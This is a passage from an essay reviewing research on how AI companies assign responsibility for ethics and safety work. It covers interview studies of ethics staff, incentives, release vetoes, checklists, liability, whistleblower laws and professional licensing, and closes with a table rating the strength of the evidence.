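Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 people at 10 organisations and compared efforts started by employees with those started by management. Employee-led work fell to a few people whom one programme manager called "responsible innovation vigilantes". Some had volunteered out of conviction, while others had been pushed into it, like the product manager at an energy company who happened to be reading about the subject when a compliance requirement approached and nobody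 else wanted the extra work. Five participants described leading such efforts as a burden, and two said they had given it up because they couldn't combine it with their main jobs. Employees who led these efforts could at least choose the problems that mattered most for their own product.

Work led by management had official backing, but it left engineers with less to decide. One engineer, who built models that analyse conversations, said that by the time a project arrived, "the ethics of it was cleared". Some companies also had central teams that advised other teams on request. The manager of one such team said some product teams came with a list of possible harms, some came only because somebody had told them to, and others needed help but did not know the advisers existed.

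The engineer's remark suggests that when a company has specialists, everyone else may stop looking for problems. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, found this among the 25 US product managers they interviewed. Some, usually at larger companies, had not acted because they believed another team was handling the problem. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this."

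Ethics teams and product managers may each be waiting for the other to act. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, who said that product managers controlled the time and money. The product managers in Smith and colleagues' interviews saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, with little independent authority over ethics. The interviews were not matched by company, so they can't show that any particular ethics team and product manager were waiting for each other. But they suggest that a company can hire ethics specialists and still have a problem of many hands.

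### The personal cost of raising problems

The ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly had to rely on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Another found out which team members had the most influence before presenting results. Frequent reorganisations could undo this work by breaking up the relationships it depended on. An intern at a large company had three bosses in three months. Some product teams called ethics work somebody else's problem and tried to hand all of it to the ethics staff, although the product teams understood the models better.

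One interviewee, called Dave in the article, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to blow the whistle, with no protection. He said people in such jobs are often too junior to make those decisions. Many participants thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said the people most invested in the work had often experienced discrimination themselves, and she often felt she had to speak up.

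Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for these accounts, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. People with the most to lose may therefore be missing, and so may people whose work went smoothly and who had little to say about barriers. Conditions have also changed since then. The review of 161 studies found more specialised jobs and more routine testing from 2023 onwards, though practitioners still reported far fewer staff for this work than for building models. It also found that start-ups have more trouble supporting the work than large companies do.

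### Pay and promotion

If safety work counts towards promotion, engineers don't have to choose between doing it and advancing their careers. Most of the evidence is about companies where it doesn't count. A product manager in Smith and colleagues' interviews said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so anyone who delays a release hurts their own chances of promotion. Volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study had trouble fitting their responsible AI work into their performance evaluations.

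Companies often judge teams by a few central measures, such as revenue or monthly users. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that their own work had to be justified by the same measures. One intern's team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity on its platform unchecked than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company did not require equally strong evidence for continuing as before.

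There are a few reports of safety work being rewarded. According to the review, some practitioners' performance targets now include high-quality documentation of how their models perform, which has motivated them to keep up this laborious task. This changes who does the work, but only for paperwork. Targets can also narrow what people try to achieve. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked one of them whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%. No such threshold existed, and deciding what would count as fair was part of the job.

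Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. They asked which of eight responsible practices each person had adopted and what support their employer provided. People who reported clear incentives were more likely to report six of the practices, and the link was strongest for audits. The other two, protecting data privacy and documenting data and models, had no clear link to incentives. This may be because people will take easy precautions without a reward but need their employer's backing for demanding ones.

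Leadership commitment, written principles and company policies were each associated with all eight practices. The largest odds ratio, 14.4, was between having a policy on generative AI and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave. The paper describes this as making the testing about fourteen times more likely, which overstates the difference, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 43% of people with a policy did, nearly nine times the share.

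Even the corrected figure is weak evidence of cause. Companies that build AI are probably more likely than others to have both a policy and people who test models. Only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing, so the estimate is imprecise. To qualify for the survey, respondents only had to use generative AI at work or put it into products, and about half were product managers. They reported their own conduct and their employer's support in the same questionnaire, so someone who thinks well of the company may have exaggerated both.

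### Authority to stop a release

An employee with the authority to stop a release doesn't have to persuade anyone that stopping is worth the money. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups worked on the problems of an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted a veto at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to internal committees, investors and board members. They thought nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop. They also wanted the company to ask first whether the product needed AI.

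The people who made these proposals had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and they may have underestimated the drawbacks of a veto. Somebody could block a useful product by mistake. If many people have a veto, each may also assume that someone else would have used it if there were a real problem.

Few of the people interviewed seem to have had such authority. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that no vice-president was willing to defend the team if it got in the way of a launch. The same article cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Some companies have set up algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects, but according to the review, these boards are rare and often lack clear authority.

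A product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues described a more modest approval process. Teams at his company enter each request for data into an internal tool, along with the data's licence terms and how it was collected. Once the request is approved, its number goes into the product's record, where security, compliance or accounting staff can look it up. The team therefore has to show that it had permission, so ethics staff don't have to uncover unapproved uses of data themselves. However, the tool covers only data, and the article doesn't report how many requests the company refused or whether its products improved.

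The timing of an intervention probably matters as much as who intervenes. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had better experiences when they reviewed a product while the team was still forming the idea. Teams often came to them after training the model, which led to a scramble before launch. A reviewer with a veto at that point has the formal power to stop the product, but using it means throwing away months of work. A reviewer with less authority may change more by seeing the design early.

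### Checklists and impact statements

A checklist or an impact assessment makes an engineer answer questions she might otherwise skip, and it leaves a record of who answered. According to the review, early studies found that fairness checklists rarely became part of daily work. By 2024, researchers found data scientists and product managers rewriting the items to suit their own tools and routines. Practitioners also said a Google guidebook on designing AI products helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked, though people must still act on the risks they notice.

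People can also fill in a form without learning anything. The review describes practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Many others feared that lack of time was turning their work into box-ticking.

This problem is older than AI. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* describes a study of the 1,000 largest US companies as listed in 1994. Most had adopted low-cost measures such as ethics codes, but they varied greatly in how far they put the codes into practice. Ruster finds a similar pattern in a 2024 study of responsible AI at large global firms. The number of companies that have a checklist is therefore a poor measure of how many use one.

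Academic researchers have had to write impact statements too. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to discuss its possible effects on society. A year later it replaced the statement with questions in a broader checklist. Such rules come late in the process, because researchers write about the consequences after they have finished the research.

Stanford University required researchers who applied to one of its AI grant programmes to describe their project's risks to society and discuss them with a panel of academics before they could receive the funds. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, reported in 2021 that 58% of the researchers they asked thought it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and the researchers were describing their own projects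 to the people who ran the scheme. Still, this is better evidence than most, because it concerns changes to the work itself.

### What outsiders fear about company documents

Companies also publish documents meant to let outsiders check on them. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova had 19 people from law, regulation and civil society look at examples in 2023, including model cards and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes". The participants valued such documents but feared that, over time, the documents could shift power from the public to the companies that write them.

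One fear was that a company would use its own documents to "head off stronger regulation" by pointing out that it already had standards. Another was that companies would take up critics' time with documents about their safest models and publish nothing about the models that most needed scrutiny. A researcher who examined Facebook's description of how Instagram ranks posts found only some of the rules in it, and suspected that the company had chosen harmless ones.

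Participants also thought the documents passed responsibility on to users. One Transparency Note described the choices that "system owners can make" and how those choices affect performance. One participant would have preferred to read about the choices Microsoft had made and what they allowed users to do. Another, reading a note on software that detects emotion in text, thought the listed limitations were so serious that disclosing them was not enough to justify selling the product.

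These are informed suspicions about companies' motives. Kawakami and colleagues did not test them, for example by checking whether legislators weakened a bill after companies published model cards. Some people refused to take part because a technology company was funding the research, which the team conducted at Microsoft, so the researchers think their participants may have been unusually favourable to the industry. If so, other critics may be even more worried.

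The participants wanted documents to record who framed the problem, what the company rewarded its staff for, and how much it paid the people who labelled the data. Those details would help outsiders see who was responsible for a decision. A company has little reason to volunteer them, so regulators would probably have to require them.

### Liability

Liability is meant to make the company that could prevent a harm pay for failing to do so. Victims usually sue the company and not the engineer, so liability affects her mainly indirectly, by giving her an argument that her managers will take seriously. The review reports that practitioners often cite legal risk to get time and money for responsible AI work, and that this works especially well in companies with established legal departments. The prospect of a law can have the same effect. Bad publicity can serve a similar purpose, and some of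 Rakova and colleagues' interviewees would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica [an American investigative newsroom] found out about …?"

Recent changes in the law give engineers more to cite. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. An engineer working on a surgical robot can use the directive to argue for more testing, but it will be of little use to one building a CV-sorting tool, because it does not cover discrimination.

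Liability can also discourage a company from finding out about a harm, as happened with the firm that designed the Texan television antenna. One participant in Kawakami and colleagues' study said that companies' legal departments worry about saying they know of a risk, since that could count against them later. An engineer who wants to write down a flaw may then meet more resistance than one who never looks for it. The law can reduce this problem by requiring companies to test, so that a company is also at fault if it doesn't look.

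### Named officers and professional licences

Some laws make a company appoint a person to oversee a risk and protect that person from the company. Under the EU's GDPR, many organisations that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale must have a data protection officer. The officer reports to top management, takes no instructions on how to do the job, and is protected from dismissal for doing it. EU law also requires most makers of medical devices to have someone responsible for regulatory compliance, who must ensure that staff check each device properly before release. The company may not penalise this person for doing so.

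These rules offer much of what Dave lacked. An engineer who builds software to read mammograms for the European market can take a concern to someone whose legal duties include release checks. The AI Act doesn't create an equivalent officer for AI in general. From December 2027, it is due to require employers that use high-risk hiring software to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. But those people will work for the employer, not the software's developer, and will see the tool only after its release.

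Evidence on what such officers achieve is mixed. Rakova and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that broadly worded privacy laws gave in-house experts more power, because companies depended on their judgement about what the law meant. The review of 161 studies draws the opposite lesson from the sociologist Lauren Edelman. She showed that US companies responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by building up personnel procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good faith even if little else had changed. These findings can both be right, because a vague law lets an officer demand more than the minimum but also lets an uninterested company do less. Protection from dismissal should help officers make such demands, but it can't make uninterested managers listen.

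A professional licence also protects an engineer who refuses to approve unsafe work. In the United States, a licensed engineer must approve the plans for many kinds of structure and can lose the licence for approving unsafe ones. If she refuses, her employer can't give the job to just anyone willing, because her replacement must also hold a licence and would run the same risk. However, most states don't require a licence for engineers who work on their employer's own manufactured products. The body that sets the licensing exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

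AI practitioners have almost no experience with licensing. A licensing board would also need to decide what a competent AI engineer must know and check. That is harder for a chatbot that answers questions about anything than for bridges, where engineers largely agree on how to calculate whether a design is strong enough.

### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws can make it less dangerous for an engineer to report a problem, though they don't give engineers a reason to look for one. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. This protection covers staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

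SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who finds that a CV-sorting tool rejects people who have been ill would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Discrimination against disabled applicants would qualify, but a harmful design that is legal would not, so the engineer has to judge whether the tool breaks the law before she knows whether she is protected.

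Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It offers the CV-sorting engineer little so far, because the high-risk requirements that her employer might breach don't apply yet.

These laws are too new for anyone to have shown whether they lead to more reports or safer products. The interviews do suggest that the laws are needed. Dave left partly because he lacked protection, and several of Ali and colleagues' participants were afraid even to let the researchers record them. But much of what those participants feared, such as a missed promotion or a reputation for being difficult, would be hard to prove in court.

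### Outsiders inside the team

REELER proposed "alignment experts" who would work within the development team on behalf of affected people. According to CORDIS, they would know social science and economics as well as technology. For a robotic exoskeleton, such an expert might involve the nurses before the engineers choose the straps.

The project also developed exercises for this purpose. In one, called a mini-public, people such as nurses and factory workers speak directly to developers and decision-makers instead of answering prepared questions. In another, roboticists act out a scene, for instance as an elderly person in a care home. A large German technology company has adopted the acting exercise. Cathrine Hasse, who led REELER, says it makes people think of issues they would otherwise miss, but CORDIS reports no test of the exercises or of the proposed profession.

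Sorenson's fieldwork with the Danish robot developers suggests that an outside expert sitting with the team could raise the operator's interests whenever a small design decision was reopened, long before any final review. But awareness may not be enough, since thinking about workers whom robots had harmed did not make those engineers feel responsible. An alignment expert who only reminds people of such harms might become the only person expected to care about them, as some ethics staff have.

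Outsiders also need time, money and independence. In cases the review cites, companies wanted specialists such as doctors to help evaluate their models but gave up because schedules didn't match or the budget was too small. When outside doctors did take part, they objected that the pressure to reach the market quickly conflicted with patient care. An expert on the developer's payroll may find it harder to raise that objection. A customer or public funder could pay for the expert instead, although a hospital that wants to save staff time might not choose someone who speaks up for its nurses.

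### How strong the evidence is

The results below from AI companies and researchers are all reports by participants, and none of the studies behind them measured whether a product became safer. The strength column shows how strong the evidence is that each arrangement works. That evidence is usually much weaker than the evidence that people need such an arrangement.

| Arrangement | How it is meant to move responsibility | Best evidence | Strength |
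|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI staff | Makes a shared duty someone's job | Interviews by Rakova and colleagues, Varanasi and Goyal and Ali and colleagues | Weak on benefits, fairly strong on obstacles |
| Pay and promotion | Lets engineers do safety work without harming their careers | Survey of 303 people by Smith and colleagues | Weak, because it can't separate cause from effect |
| Authority to stop a release | Removes the need to persuade product managers | One product manager's account of a data-approval tool | Very weak |
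| Checklists and impact assessments | Make engineers answer questions they might skip | Practitioners' reports of finding overlooked risks | Weak |
| Impact statements tied to funding | Make researchers consider harm before they start | Stanford survey in which 58% reported an influence on their project | Weak to moderate |
| Published company documents | Let outsiders hold the company to account | 19 interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, which record fears about the documents | Very weak |
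| Liability | Makes harm expensive for the company | Repeated reports that legal risk wins staff time and money | Moderate for attention, untested for safety |
| Named officers | Give one person a duty and protection from the employer | Studies of privacy officers | Mixed, and indirect for AI |
| Professional licences | Make unsafe work risky for the engineer and replacements scarce | Practice in other branches of engineering | Untested for AI |
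| Whistleblower protection | Makes reporting a danger safer | Ethics staff's accounts of fearing the consequences | Untested |
| Alignment experts | Bring affected people's interests into design | REELER's fieldwork on whom robot makers overlook | Untested |
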